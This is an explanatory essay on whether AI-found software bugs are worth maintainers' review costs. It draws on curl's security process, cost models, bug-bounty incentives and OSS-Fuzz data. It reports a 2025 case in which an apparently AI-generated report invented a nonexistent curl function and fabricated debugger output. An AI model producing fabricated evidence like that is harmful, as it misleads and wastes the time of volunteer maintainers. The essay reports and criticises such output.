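# Are bugs found by language models worth the cost of reviewing them?

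## What happens to a bug report

A bug is a mistake in a program that makes it do something its programmers did not intend. Every sizable program has some, and people who run into one often report it to whoever maintains the program. Until recently, people found nearly all the bugs that were reported, usually because something had failed on their own computer, sometimes because they had spent days reading code in search of a flaw. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now search code for bugs too, and their reports reach the same people through the same channels. Whether those bugs are worth reviewing depends a good deal on what people have to do with each report.

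### Old software, few people

The argument is sharpest over mature open-source projects. Anyone may read, copy and change open-source code. A mature project has usually existed for decades, runs inside a great many other products, and has already come through most of the tests its maintainers could think of. (A maintainer is a person who decides what goes into a project and answers the reports that people send, often as a volunteer.)

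curl is a good specimen, and an unusually well documented one, because its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blogs about nearly everything that happens to it. It is a tool and a code library for moving data over the internet. It began in November 1996 as a little over 100 lines of code that a Brazilian student, Rafael Sagula, posted online, as Stenberg (2026) recalled in *30 years of Internet transfers with curl*. By February 2026 it had grown to about 180,000 lines, and Stenberg estimated that it ran in up to 30 billion places, according to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, an account of a talk Stenberg gave at the FOSDEM conference in Brussels.

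The maintainers have tested curl heavily, so a bug found in it today has usually been missed by many people and tools. The slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) list non-stop fuzzing (running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures) and static analysis (searching source code for defects without running it) among the checks. In October 2026 the security company Aisle, which uses AI tools, completed the fifth official outside audit of curl, according to *A curl audit by Aisle* (Stenberg, 2026).

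Very few people deal with a bug report. Stenberg (2026) explained in *The 2026 curl team* that 1,545 people have contributed at least one change to curl, but the team that assesses security reports had six members in October 2026, and nobody pays them for being on it. That is a big team for open source. Stenberg told his FOSDEM audience that the median project has one maintainer.

### Bugs and vulnerabilities

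A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could use to do harm. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities, and whether a bug is one often depends more on the circumstances in which the code runs than on the code itself. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which works with widely used open-source projects such as Kubernetes, gives an example in its guidance to maintainers. If a program already requires full administrator rights, a way to perform administrator actions through it gives an attacker nothing new.

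Some projects publish rules for separating security vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. The curl project's disclosure policy lists faults that it normally treats as ordinary bugs. The list includes small memory leaks. It also includes most crashes that a hostile server can cause, because such a server can already do plenty of damage by stalling or sending endless data. Faults that depend on tricking a user into typing a bad command are listed too, because an attacker who can do that could have the user type something far worse.

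In a harder case, a reporter told curl in December 2025 that it could, in some set-ups, accept a website's security certificate for an address that the certificate did not cover. The bug was hard to exploit because the address had to begin with a dot, which the internet's naming system does not allow, and an attacker would in most cases already need some access to the victim's own system. Nobody doubted that the bug was real, and the maintainers fixed it, but they declined to call it a vulnerability. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that settles such disputes. MITRE asked curl for its reasons three times over four months and sided with curl in June 2026, as Stenberg (2026) describes in *a CVE dispute*.

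### From submission to release

Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described how the curl project handled suspected vulnerabilities as of September 2025. On 11 August 2025, for example, Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding vulnerabilities, reported a flaw in how curl handled cookies, the small pieces of data that websites store on visitors' devices. Under certain conditions, curl read past the end of a small block of memory, and an unencrypted connection could then overwrite a cookie set by an encrypted one.

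Reports like this came in through HackerOne, a website that manages security reports for many organisations. Only the reporter and the curl security team, which then had seven members, could see them. This secrecy is part of a custom called coordinated disclosure. Whoever finds a vulnerability keeps it private for an agreed time, called the embargo, while the maintainers make a fix, so that attackers do not learn of it before users can install the fix. On average, someone on the team first replied within an hour.

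The next step was triage, which means reading a report and deciding whether it is real, how serious it is and whether it is new. At curl this took from hours to several days and usually involved several team members, who questioned the reporter, argued among themselves and tried the reproducer if there was one. A reproducer is an input or small program that triggers the reported fault. A good one spares the maintainer a lot of guessing, but CNCF warns of misleading demonstrations that copy a piece of the project's code and attack the copy, which proves very little about the program people run.

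Most reports at this stage turned out to describe no security problem, and the team closed them. Some described ordinary bugs, and the team moved those conversations to the public bug tracker. A small fraction described vulnerabilities. A report of a defect that does not exist is a false positive. The confirmed share, or precision, is the fraction of reports that the receiving project accepts as what they claim to be. A real bug that the reporter wrongly labelled a vulnerability, such as the certificate bug, is not a false positive, but it lowers the confirmed share.

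For a confirmed vulnerability, the team and the reporter worked out whether the severity was low, medium, high or critical. In curl's policy, "critical" means that a remote attacker can easily take over a machine with a common configuration, without the user doing anything. "Low" covers problems that are very hard or unlikely to trigger, for example because they depend on exact timing or on an option that hardly anyone uses. People often disagree about these ratings. curl rated the cookie flaw low, according to *CURL-CVE-2025-9086* in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software. Another OSV entry, *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), gives it a 7.5, which counts as high. That score comes from CVSS, a standard formula, with inputs that rate the flaw as easy to attack over a network and able to take down a service. curl's maintainers consider CVSS broken and do not use it. Their official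 advisory, curl's *CVE-2025-9086* (2025), classes the flaw as a vulnerability in curl's library, which other programs build on, but not in the command-line tool, which had the same fault.

The team wrote a first patch (a change to the code that removes the fault) while deciding how severe the vulnerability was, partly to check that it had understood the problem. It quickly added patches for low and medium vulnerabilities to the public code, without mentioning security, so they got some weeks of testing before the next release. It held back patches for high and critical vulnerabilities until about 48 hours before the release, because anyone who studies a patch may work out the vulnerability it fixes. It could not wait until the release itself because curl's testing systems work on public code.

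The team spent the rest of the time on documentation. For each vulnerability it wrote an advisory explaining the mistake, the versions affected, the change that introduced it and the change that fixed it. It also assigned a CVE number, which identifies the vulnerability in a public catalogue. curl has the authority to assign these numbers for its own code. About a week before the release, the team alerted a private mailing list for the makers of open-source operating systems, many of which include curl, so that they could prepare updates. For the cookie flaw, it did this on 5 September 2025. The fixed version and the advisory came out together on 10 September, thirty days after the report. curl normally makes a release every eight weeks, so a reporter would rarely have had to wait longer than that. The team then published the original report, as it does with every report, valid or not.

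As a last step, the reporter could claim a bug bounty, a payment to outsiders for valid vulnerability reports. curl paid from 500 dollars for a low-severity flaw to 10,000 for a critical one, and the record for the cookie flaw lists an award of 505 dollars. curl ended its bounty in January 2026 after a flood of worthless reports, which Stenberg suspected people were sending for the money.

CNCF adds a further stage outside the project, in which everyone who runs the software has to install the new version. The fix doesn't protect them until they do.

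### The route since October 2026

Curl still follows much of this procedure, but since 26 October 2026 it has required people to file low and medium vulnerabilities publicly on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, and it keeps only high and critical ones private. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) attributed the change entirely to the number of reports, which had overloaded all the key maintainers. He did not expect each report to take less work in public, but he hoped that more people would share the work. He admitted that attackers get slightly longer to look at minor flaws before a fix ships.

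A maintainer now marks each public report for assessment and later replaces that mark with a verdict of none, low or medium, which anyone may dispute (Stenberg, 2026, *Scrutinize our assessments*). The project still sends the details to the CVE catalogue only on release day, so a flaw can be public on GitHub for several weeks before most of the world's security software picks it up. By early December most reports were arriving by the public route, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] December 5, 2026*.

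Maintainers still handle the worst flaws cautiously. After receiving one high-severity report in the autumn of 2026, the curl team kept the details private and moved its next release forward by a few weeks, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

### How a language model comes to write a report

A language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. The text includes a lot of source code, along with bug reports, patches and advisories, and further training gets the model to follow instructions. When someone gives it a file of code and asks for flaws, it describes where the code might go wrong. Developers now commonly connect the model to tools so that it can also open other files, build the program, and run it to see whether it fails. If the program fails, the model has a reproducer and can base its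 report on that. But it can also write a report without having seen a failure. If it isn't allowed to run anything and nobody checks the result, it can describe a nonexistent fault as fluently as a real one.

curl received a notorious example in May 2025. The reporter claimed to have found a new attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the web's main protocol, and supplied a demonstration and the output of a debugger, a tool for inspecting a running program. It all looked credible. The function at the centre of the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was made up. Maintainers call such reports, which read well and are wrong or empty, AI slop. Stenberg said at FOSDEM that he had wasted far too much time on this one.

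Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that slop of that kind has almost disappeared from curl's inbox since the spring of 2026. The reports that replaced it are mostly accurate and often include a good reproducer, and all of the hundreds that curl had received in the preceding few months involved AI to some extent. They are also very long, often hundreds of lines, and are frequently wrong about whether a bug is a vulnerability. Stenberg notes that human reporters make the same mistake.

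### The disagreement

The case for reading these reports is that the models find real defects that everyone else has missed. Stenberg makes this case himself, although he has complained loudly about the AI-generated reports he receives. At FOSDEM he described tools that detected comments that no longer matched the code, and places where curl relied on a wrong assumption about another project's library. He said ordinary analysers do not look for the second kind of error because they examine only the code in front of them. People are also bad at finding such errors, since reviewing code is dull and they get tired. Stenberg argues that rejecting a report of a proven vulnerability because one dislikes the technology that found it only leaves users exposed. He also has a commercial reason, since he and a few other maintainers sell curl support to customers who expect secure releases.

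The opposing argument is that reviewing the models' reports takes more of the few available reviewers' time than the results justify. A report takes little effort to generate, but according to Stenberg's slides, assessing one takes hours to days, and the better reports take longer (presumably because nobody can dismiss them at a glance). Much of what the maintainer learns may also be useless. Stenberg complains of flaws that appear only under bizarre combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use.

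Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, writes that when he led security for the programming language Go, he taught new colleagues that they owed every vulnerability reporter a prompt answer, because the reporter was bringing them rare knowledge and keeping it quiet. He thinks the knowledge is no longer rare, since maintainers can run the models themselves, and that keeping it quiet no longer helps, since attackers can run them too. In his view, the scarce thing now is judgement about which findings are real, and a stranger who forwards a model's output doesn't supply it. Wolf and Cochran (2026) state their complaint in the title of their post on GitHub's blog, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

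Valsorda and Stenberg disagree less than this suggests, since both accept that the models find real flaws. Valsorda doubts that a project needs outsiders to report those flaws, but Stenberg doubts that a project can safely leave reports unread, whoever sends them.

Whether these bugs are worth reviewing depends on whose time and money are counted. Whoever runs the model spends some computing time and may get public credit for the find. The maintainer spends evenings reviewing reports. For every CVE record that results, security teams around the world also have to check and update their copies of curl. Stenberg says this work doesn't fall on his project, but that the project should take it into account anyway. Users benefit when a fix prevents an attack, though they will probably never know that there was a report.

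Whether reviewing these reports is worthwhile also depends on which findings count. In November 2026, curl's maintainers reviewed a batch of suspected vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, the AI company Anthropic's service for scanning open-source code. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) sorts them into confirmed vulnerabilities, findings that were "just a bug", and findings that were not bugs. Reviewing such a batch can look like an excellent use of a volunteer's week if every real bug counts, but a poor one if only vulnerabilities do. It also looks less worthwhile if bugs that no user had run into are excluded, since Stenberg remarks that AI tends to find bugs of that kind.

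## How the cost of reviewing a report is counted

People who argue about machine-found bugs often mean different things by "cost per bug". Some mean the price of running a language model over a body of code, while others also include all the labour between that run and a fix that users can install. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) separate the two with a simple accounting model in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*.

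### Five costs

The cost model divides the work on vulnerabilities into five stages.

| Symbol | Stage | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| C_G | Generation: running the language model and its tools over the code | q × (T_in × r_in + T_out × r_out) + C_tools |
| C_V | Validation: reproducing each suspected flaw and discarding duplicates and false ones | N_c × h_v × w_v |
| C_I | Proof of impact: showing what an attacker could do with the flaw | N_s × h_i × w_i |
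| C_R | Remediation: preparing a patch, tests and an explanation | N_s × h_r × w_r |
| C_T | Triage: prioritising, disclosing, reviewing and shipping the fix | N_s × h_t × w_t |

In the first row, q is the number of language model runs. T_in and T_out are the average numbers of input and output tokens (words or pieces of words) per run, and r_in and r_out are the prices per token. C_tools covers the other costs, such as the computers that build and run the program under test.

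In the other rows, h is the hours one item takes at that stage, and w is the hourly cost of the person doing the work. N_c is the number of candidates (suspected flaws), π_s is the fraction of them that prove to be genuine vulnerabilities, and N_s = N_c × π_s is the number of genuine ones. If the finder sends every candidate to the project, π_s is the confirmed share.

Two formulas follow. The cost per validated finding is

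C_finding = (C_G + C_V) / (N_c × π_s)

and the cost per accepted fix is

C_accepted = (C_G + C_V + C_R + C_T) / (N_c × π_s)

The second formula leaves out the cost of proving impact. Pesoli and colleagues add that cost only when somebody needs evidence that an attacker could exploit the flaw, and they then also multiply the divisor by π_e, the fraction of genuine vulnerabilities that are exploitable.

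Suppose a search costs 1,000 dollars and yields 100 candidates, and checking each one takes an hour of a 100-dollar expert. If one candidate in five is genuine, a validated finding costs 550 dollars, of which the search accounts for 50. If one in ten is genuine, it costs 1,100. Remediation and triage behave differently, because people do that work only on the genuine findings. Putting the table's formulas into the second equation makes this visible:

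C_accepted = (C_G / N_c + h_v × w_v) / π_s + h_r × w_r + h_t × w_t

If the share of reports that are confirmed halves, the terms in brackets double and the other terms stay the same. When language models are wrong more often, nearly all of the extra cost comes from checking reports.

### Who does the checking

The cost model counts validation as part of producing a finding, so the finder pays for it. The model includes triage costs only for genuine findings, which assumes that maintainers spend no time on false reports.

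That is accurate if the finder checks every candidate before sending it. If somebody forwards a language model's output unchecked, the maintainer has to check it instead. The total in the formula stays the same, but most of the cost moves from the sender to the maintainer. Pesoli and colleagues write that open-source maintainers may do much of this work unpaid, and they argue that an organisation that searches for bugs should also pay for the validation and the candidate patch before it contacts the project.

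(In the cost model's terms, most of what curl's security team calls triage is validation.)

*The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) lists the work that curl's maintainers do for each report, which includes some form of every stage in the table except running the search. Stenberg later advised reporters to supply a reproducer and a patch, because otherwise someone on the receiving end has to make them. He considers even an imperfect patch most of the way to a finished one.

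### A worked example

The best-known figures for time per report are also from curl. Stenberg (2025) writes in *Death by a thousand slops* that every report takes three or four people perhaps 30 minutes each, and sometimes up to three hours. That makes 1.5 to 12 person-hours per report. By early July 2025, about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to describe genuine vulnerabilities, so the team was reviewing about twenty reports for each one. At that rate, each confirmed vulnerability took 30 to 240 person-hours of review.

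If 15% of reports are confirmed, this falls to between 10 and 80 hours. Curl's confirmed share was roughly this high in the spring of 2026. In the week that Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026* describes, one report in seven proved to be a vulnerability.

The lower ends of these ranges are probably closer to the average, since Stenberg wrote that a review usually takes 30 minutes and occasionally three hours. But even 30 hours per confirmed vulnerability is a lot for volunteers. Stenberg wrote that some of his teammates might have only three hours a week for curl, so those 30 hours would take one of them ten weeks. Eight reports came in during the week before he published the post, which would take 12 to 96 person-hours to review.

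The 15% case is too kind in one respect, because it combines a confirmed share from 2026 with reading times from 2025. By October 2026 Stenberg was speaking of hours to days per report. If a report occupies one person for an eight-hour day and 15% are vulnerabilities, each vulnerability costs 53 hours, which is more than the low estimate for 2025 when the confirmed share was a third as high. (He added that once the team has confirmed a problem, the fix itself is usually quick.)

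The total cost also depends on the number of reports. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one security report a day, about twice the rate of 2025, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on them. A project can spend less review time per vulnerability than it used to and still need more time in total than its maintainers have.

### Two weak points in the example

The example assumes that a false report takes as long to deal with as a true one. Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026) make the same assumption in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, an economic model of bug bounties. They acknowledge that it is open to challenge, since dismissing an obviously worthless report takes less time than verifying a real one.

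The time counted per vulnerability can depend heavily on whether failed reports are assumed to take as long as true ones. If 5% of reports are confirmed, nineteen fail for each one that succeeds. If a true report takes 12 person-hours and a failed one takes one person 15 minutes (an invented figure), the total is about 17 person-hours per vulnerability. Counting 12 person-hours for every report gives 240.

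The evidence from 2025, though, suggests that worthless reports could not be dismissed quickly. Stenberg gave his figures while complaining about such reports, and he spoke of wasting three hours on one. The made-up HTTP/3 report also took up too much of his time. More recent reports that mistake an ordinary bug for a vulnerability cannot be rejected at a glance either. Stenberg does say that the team could quickly judge over 90% of submissions to be below high severity, but that only limits how bad a flaw could be, and the team still has to decide whether it is a vulnerability at all.

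The example's other weakness is that it gives no value to anything except a vulnerability. Many of the six reports that failed in that April week described ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which are also worth fixing. If three of the six led to useful repairs, the team got four useful results from seven reports and spent between 2.6 and 21 hours per useful result. This doesn't show whether an ordinary bug is worth that much of a security team's time.

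### Other measurements of reading time

Two studies offer something firmer than one maintainer's recollection, although neither measures quite the same thing.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng et al., 2026) reports interviews with developers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who check every warning from the company's static-analysis tool by hand. They spend 10 to 20 minutes on each warning on average, and more than three-quarters of the warnings are false. A volunteer who gets several hundred lines of prose from a stranger probably needs longer than these employees, who read short warnings of familiar kinds about their own company's code.

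*Copilot or Culprit* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) examined 120,918 public bug reports from 101 open-source projects, dated January 2024 to September 2026. It had no record of the hours maintainers spent, so it counted their visible actions in the first 30 days, such as asking for information, running a test, investigating the code or suggesting a fix. Reports with no sign of AI use averaged 2.0 actions. When a person had run into the bug and used AI to help investigate or report it, maintainers took 0.46 more actions than on comparable reports to the same project in the same quarter. When AI had discovered the bug, they took 0.93 fewer.

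Liu and colleagues measured how much attention maintainers gave to reports of AI-discovered bugs, which doesn't show how much work the reports take to review. Fewer than 20% got even one reply from a maintainer. Of the 160 that projects closed within 90 days, 96 never received a clear verdict, and 71 of those closed without a follow-up comment. A report can get little attention because it is easy to review or because nobody has opened it. The count also gives a one-line question the same weight as a day of testing. Still, it shows that many maintainers leave reports unanswered when reading them would take more time than they have.

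### A cheap scan and an expensive pile of findings

In his talk in October 2026, Stenberg cited an AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost 315 dollars and returned 3,560 findings. Reading them would have cost 128,000 dollars, about 400 times as much as the scan.

The figure comes from Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners*, a blog post by the company's chief information security officer, David Lindner. The company ran the scan itself and paid the 315 dollars for the language model. The 128,000 dollars is an estimate that assumes an engineer who costs 72 dollars an hour spends half an hour on each of the 3,560 findings. Lindner calls half an hour conservative but cites no measurement, and nobody at the company seems to have read all 3,560. He concedes that many of the findings are not worth triaging.

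Contrast Security has an interest in the result. Lindner's post recommends "runtime visibility" (tools that watch applications while they run), and the company also uses its scanning tests on a sales page to promote such protection.

At the 10 to 20 minutes per finding that Tencent's developers need, reviewing would cost about 43,000 to 85,000 dollars. If engineers read only the 1,000 findings that the scanner rated as high severity, at half an hour each, it would cost 36,000 dollars. Even these lower estimates are more than a hundred times the price of the scan.

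The gap depends far more on how well somebody has filtered the findings. Contrast Security also tried a more elaborate scan, in which several AI agents each looked for one class of vulnerability and traced how data moved through the program. It judged these findings much better than the crude scan's, but did not finish because it estimated that covering the whole application would cost $43,000 to $107,000 in language-model fees. With the reduced cost of reading the findings added, the estimated total was $65,000 to $150,000, about the same as for the crude scan.

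A company that scans its own code may not care much which of the two scans it buys, since it pays for scanning and review from the same budget. In open source, the person running the scan pays for the scanning and the maintainers pay for the review, so the crude scan is a much better deal for the person running it.

Reviewing reports can also cost about as much as finding them. Anthropic's Claude found vulnerabilities in Firefox in early 2026, and Anthropic sent 112 reports to Mozilla, the browser's maker. Mozilla accepted 22 of them as vulnerabilities. Pesoli and colleagues assumed that checking a report took between half an hour and two hours, at 100 to 250 dollars an hour, which gives a total of 5,600 to 56,000 dollars. They assumed that the search cost 5,000 to 20,000 dollars. They present these numbers as a sensitivity check, and neither company has published the real ones. The same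 assumptions give 2.5 to 10 hours of review per accepted vulnerability, far fewer than in the curl example.

### Why senders skip the checking

A bug bounty pays the sender of a successful report and charges nothing for a failed one. People were complaining about the resulting invalid reports long before language models. Organisations marked 54% of all submissions to the bounty site HackerOne as invalid before it began tackling the problem in 2015, according to *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016). On a rival site, Bugcrowd, the share was 34.5% for public programmes between 2013 and mid-2015.

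Laszka and colleagues explain this with a formula for what a bounty hunter gains:

U = b × Φ × D(t) − W × (t + v)

Here b is the average bounty, and D(t) is the number of suspected flaws the hunter finds in t hours of searching. Φ is the fraction of those flaws that are valid, W is the value of an hour of the hunter's time, and v is the number of hours spent checking suspected flaws before sending them.

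The checking time v appears only as a cost to the hunter. Checking removes invalid reports but adds no valid ones, because the hunter would have sent those anyway. The hunter therefore does best by not checking, whatever the size of the bounty. The organisation pays a processing cost for every report it receives.

curl's own figures show how this looked from the sender's side. By July 2025 the project had paid over 90,000 dollars for 81 vulnerabilities, about 1,100 dollars each. At a confirmed share of 5%, an average report was worth about 55 dollars to its sender, and a language model could write one in minutes. The same report cost the curl team at least an hour and a half.

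Charging people to submit reports would change how much they expect to earn. If curl had asked for a 60-dollar deposit and kept it when a report failed, a sender who is right 5% of the time would have expected to lose a little on each report, while one who is right half the time would still have expected to make more than 500 dollars. Laszka and colleagues, writing in 2016, traced the idea to the security researcher Stuart Schechter in 2002. They thought it would put off too many hunters and noted that nobody had adopted it. The bounty platform Cantina now takes a deposit on each submission and keeps it if the report is spam or low-effort AI output, as Oyama and colleagues describe. Stenberg considered a refundable fee in 2025 but found it rather hostile for a project that wants to be open to anyone, and he added that managing money is painful.

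Laszka and colleagues compared three milder remedies. An accuracy threshold admits only hunters whose past reports were mostly valid, a rate limit caps how many reports each hunter may send, and a deduction lowers a hunter's payments for each invalid report. In their numerical example, a valid report was worth ten times the cost of processing a report, and some hunters were much better at checking than others. The best deduction improved the organisation's net gain by 52%, the best accuracy threshold by 31% and the best rate limit by 13%. These percentages depend on parameters they chose for illustration, but their reason for preferring the deduction holds more generally. It lets each hunter decide how much checking is worth doing.

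All three remedies work only if senders have something to lose. Stenberg noted that HackerOne already lowers the reputation of people whose reports fail, but that newcomers can open another account the next week.

Stricter rules can also drive off skilled, honest hunters. Some platforms have capped new hunters at one report a day or demanded a working demonstration of every flaw. Oyama and colleagues point out that such rules burden honest hunters but not attackers, who never submit reports. In their model, a rule that shrinks the pool of skilled hunters from about 26 to 9 lets attackers reach more of the serious flaws first. The software's owner benefits only if reading reports was costing it more than a certain threshold. But the model contains no worthless reports, so it leaves out the main benefit such rules are meant to bring and can't be used to judge whether a particular rule is worth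 having.

A bigger problem for the whole bounty explanation is that its formula predicts nobody will search if the bounty is zero. curl stopped paying in January 2026, and by May it had more reports than ever. Stenberg had half expected this, because many senders seemed to sincerely believe they were helping. Public credit is also a reward, and like money it goes only to successful reports. Language models also reduce the time a search takes, so even a small reward may be enough. Ending bounties removes one reason to send unchecked reports, but it doesn't give senders more reason to check them.

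### Fixes per maintainer-hour

Pesoli and colleagues conclude that open-source projects should judge a bug-finding campaign by the number of accepted fixes per maintainer-hour, counting all the hours maintainers put in, including those spent on reports they rejected. Announcements usually give the number of suspected flaws found for a given number of dollars, which is the wrong measure of both output and cost.

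In the worked example for curl in 2025, reviewers find one vulnerability for every 30 to 240 hours of reading, not counting the time to write a patch or an advisory. A finder can increase the number of vulnerabilities per maintainer hour by checking candidates, attaching a reproducer and proposing a patch that the project can use. Finding more bugs does not increase it if maintainers' hours rise in proportion.

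The measure doesn't account for how much harm a fix prevents, which is the reason for reading reports. It counts a fix for a trivial fault the same as a fix for a critical one, so a campaign could do well by sending only small, easy repairs, and a maintainer could improve the figure by reading only the simplest reports.

It also needs data that hardly anyone publishes. Pesoli and colleagues ask the people behind such campaigns to disclose how many reports they submitted, how many the project accepted, and how many hours the finders and the maintainers each spent. For the Firefox campaign, the numbers of submitted and accepted reports are public, but the hours Mozilla's engineers spent on them are not.

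## Fuzzing: reports that carry their own proof

In the curl examples, maintainers spent most of their review time finding out whether a report was true. Fuzzers spare maintainers much of that work, because a fuzzer reports a fault only after it has made the program fail. It also saves the input that caused the failure, so the maintainer can usually repeat it. Fuzzing dates from 1990, and Google has run it on open-source projects at a large scale since 2016, which has left a long public record of how often the reports are correct.

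### How a fuzzer searches

To fuzz a code library, programmers write a fuzz target, a small test program that turns the fuzzer's generated bytes into input the library accepts and calls the library with it. For example, the fuzz target for libpng, a library that handles PNG images, loads and processes each generated file as a picture, according to *Not In My Git Yard* (2026).

Random bytes hardly ever look like a picture, so a fuzzer that only guessed would seldom get past the library's first checks. Coverage-guided fuzzers build on inputs that have already got somewhere. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, set out the procedure:

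1. The user supplies seed inputs, such as a few valid PNG files. The fuzzer runs the program on them and records its coverage, meaning which parts of the code ran.
2. The fuzzer picks an input from its pool and mutates it, for example by flipping a bit or increasing a number.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input.
4. If the program fails, the fuzzer reports the failure together with the input.
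5. If the program doesn't fail but runs code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the mutated input to the pool. Then it returns to step 2, until its time runs out.

Because of step 5, an input that gets past one check becomes the starting point for attempts on the next.

Many memory errors don't make a program fail, though. A program that reads a few bytes past the end of a block of memory often gets whatever is stored there and carries on. Sanitizers solve this by building extra checks into the program, which then stops as soon as it breaks a rule. *Fuzzing* (Böhme and Cadar, 2020) describes this as injecting assertions. One common sanitizer catches illegal memory accesses and leaks, and others catch the use of memory that the program never filled, undefined arithmetic, and clashes between parts of a program that run at the same time. A user might never notice an error like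 curl's cookie flaw, a read past the end of a small block, but a sanitizer would catch it if some input triggered it.

### What the maintainer receives

OSS-Fuzz is Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects. A project's developers write the fuzz targets and the build instructions, and Google's computers build the software and run the targets. When a run fails, the system checks whether the bug has been found before, shrinks the input to a smaller one that still causes the failure, and searches the project's history for the range of changes that introduced the fault. If the bug is new, the system files a report.

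Ding and Le Goues reprint a report that OSS-Fuzz filed on 10 January 2020 about binutils, a set of tools for working with compiled programs. The report listed the fuzz target, the sanitizer, the type of fault (an arithmetic overflow) and a two-day window in December when the fault had entered the code, and it linked to the input that triggered the fault. The next day OSS-Fuzz ran that input on the updated program, which no longer failed, and marked the bug as fixed. It made the report public thirty days later.

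A maintainer who doubts a fuzzing report can check it by running the input that caused the crash, and can later use the same input to test the patch. Nobody has to work out whether the function named in the report exists, as curl's team had to with the made-up HTTP/3 attack. In the cost model of Pesoli and colleagues, validation becomes almost entirely a machine cost. The crash doesn't show why the program failed or whether an attacker could exploit it, so someone still has to find the cause, judge the severity and write the fix.

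### What OSS-Fuzz found

Ding and Le Goues analysed 23,907 OSS-Fuzz reports on 316 projects, dated from May 2016 to October 2020. About 52% were hangs, memory exhaustion or crashes that mainly make the software unavailable. Another 23% were logic errors, such as numeric overflows. Dangerous memory reads, which can leak private data, made up 14%. Buffer overflow writes, the type most likely to let an attacker run their own code, made up 2%, or 438 bugs. A project with rules like curl's would treat much of the first group as ordinary bugs.

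The fuzzers found these bugs quickly, with a median of 5 days from the faulty change to the report, though the median for hangs was 32 days. A quick report takes less work to handle, since whoever made the change probably still remembers it. Some projects also fuzz every change for about ten minutes. But the median covers only the bugs that fuzzers found, so it leaves out any bug that has gone unnoticed for ten years.

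The reports also came in bursts after long quiet spells. Ding and Le Goues warned that a sudden pile of bugs can overwhelm developers and make them defensive, years before curl's maintainers had the same trouble with language models. They also describe a reason to fix trivial bugs. If nearly every input hits the same shallow fault, the fuzzer can't explore the code behind it. OSS-Fuzz checked 16,211 bugs for this problem and found that 11% blocked the fuzzer in this way.

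Ding and Le Goues classified 3,139 reports, or 13%, as flaky, meaning that the input did not reliably reproduce the failure. Hangs were flaky 30% of the time and memory exhaustion 20%, perhaps because both depend on what else the machine is doing. The real number of flaky crashes is higher, since OSS-Fuzz normally reports failures it can't repeat only when they occur very often. Developers left most of the flaky bugs unfixed, apparently because a fuzzer's report without a dependable reproducer is not much better than any other unproven claim.

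According to its project page, Google's *OSS-Fuzz* had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects as of May 2025. "Vulnerability" probably means less here than it does at curl. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARVO* that OSS-Fuzz automatically labels a crash as a likely security problem, based on the sanitizer's output and the list of functions that were running. They linked only 221 of 6,138 such bugs to a CVE number. Ding and Le Goues had found CVE records for just 98 of their 23,907 bugs, and suspected that developers either didn't know about CVE records or didn't want the paperwork. Many of these crashes would probably also be of little use to an attacker, and neither study separates that explanation from underreporting.

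### When a crash report is wrong

ARVO is a collection of old vulnerabilities that researchers can rebuild and trigger again. To make it, Mei and colleagues started with 10,440 OSS-Fuzz records of security bugs that the service had marked as reproducible and fixed. They classed 1,519 of them, about 15%, as false positives. For these, the recorded input did not produce the expected result even on the original programs that OSS-Fuzz had archived.

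They use "false positive" more broadly than a maintainer would. Some of the 1,519 were crashes that nobody could trigger consistently. Others were real bugs for which OSS-Fuzz had recorded the wrong fix, and more than 300 still crashed the newest version of the software. So at most about 12% of the records described faults that may not have existed, and the true share is lower if any of the rest were also real bugs with the wrong fix on record.

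Even if all 1,519 had been worthless, 85% of the records would have been valid, whereas about 5% of curl's reports in the first half of 2025 described vulnerabilities. This comparison favors the fuzzers, because Mei and colleagues left out every report that OSS-Fuzz had already marked as unreproducible or unfixed, but the gap is still very large.

Wrongly recorded fixes may do more harm than reports of crashes that never existed. In one case, OSS-Fuzz marked a memory error as fixed by a change that had only edited a README file. The actual fix came nearly two years later. Because OSS-Fuzz publishes its reports after it records a fix, attackers could look up the crashing input while the software was still vulnerable. A crash is good evidence that a fault exists, but the crash can disappear without a repair if a change to the fuzz target or build settings keeps the input from reaching the fault.

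Duplicates get through as well. Of the 6,138 bugs that Mei and colleagues rebuilt, 1,550 shared a fix with another one. (A single patch can repair several separate faults, so not all of these were true duplicates.)

A fuzzer's reproducer may also stop working if a maintainer puts the report aside for a few years. In a random sample of 100 old vulnerabilities, Mei and colleagues found that OSS-Fuzz's own tool could rebuild and trigger only 37, mostly because the programs' dependencies had changed. ARVO could rebuild and trigger 81.

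### Errors that don't crash

A fuzzer detects a bug only if something makes the program visibly stop. It would have missed curl's certificate bug, because curl accepted the wrong certificate and kept running. Programmers can catch more bugs by adding checks that stop the program when a result breaks a rule. Google (2017) reported that OSS-Fuzz could find not only memory errors but also logic errors, such as an arithmetic mistake in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

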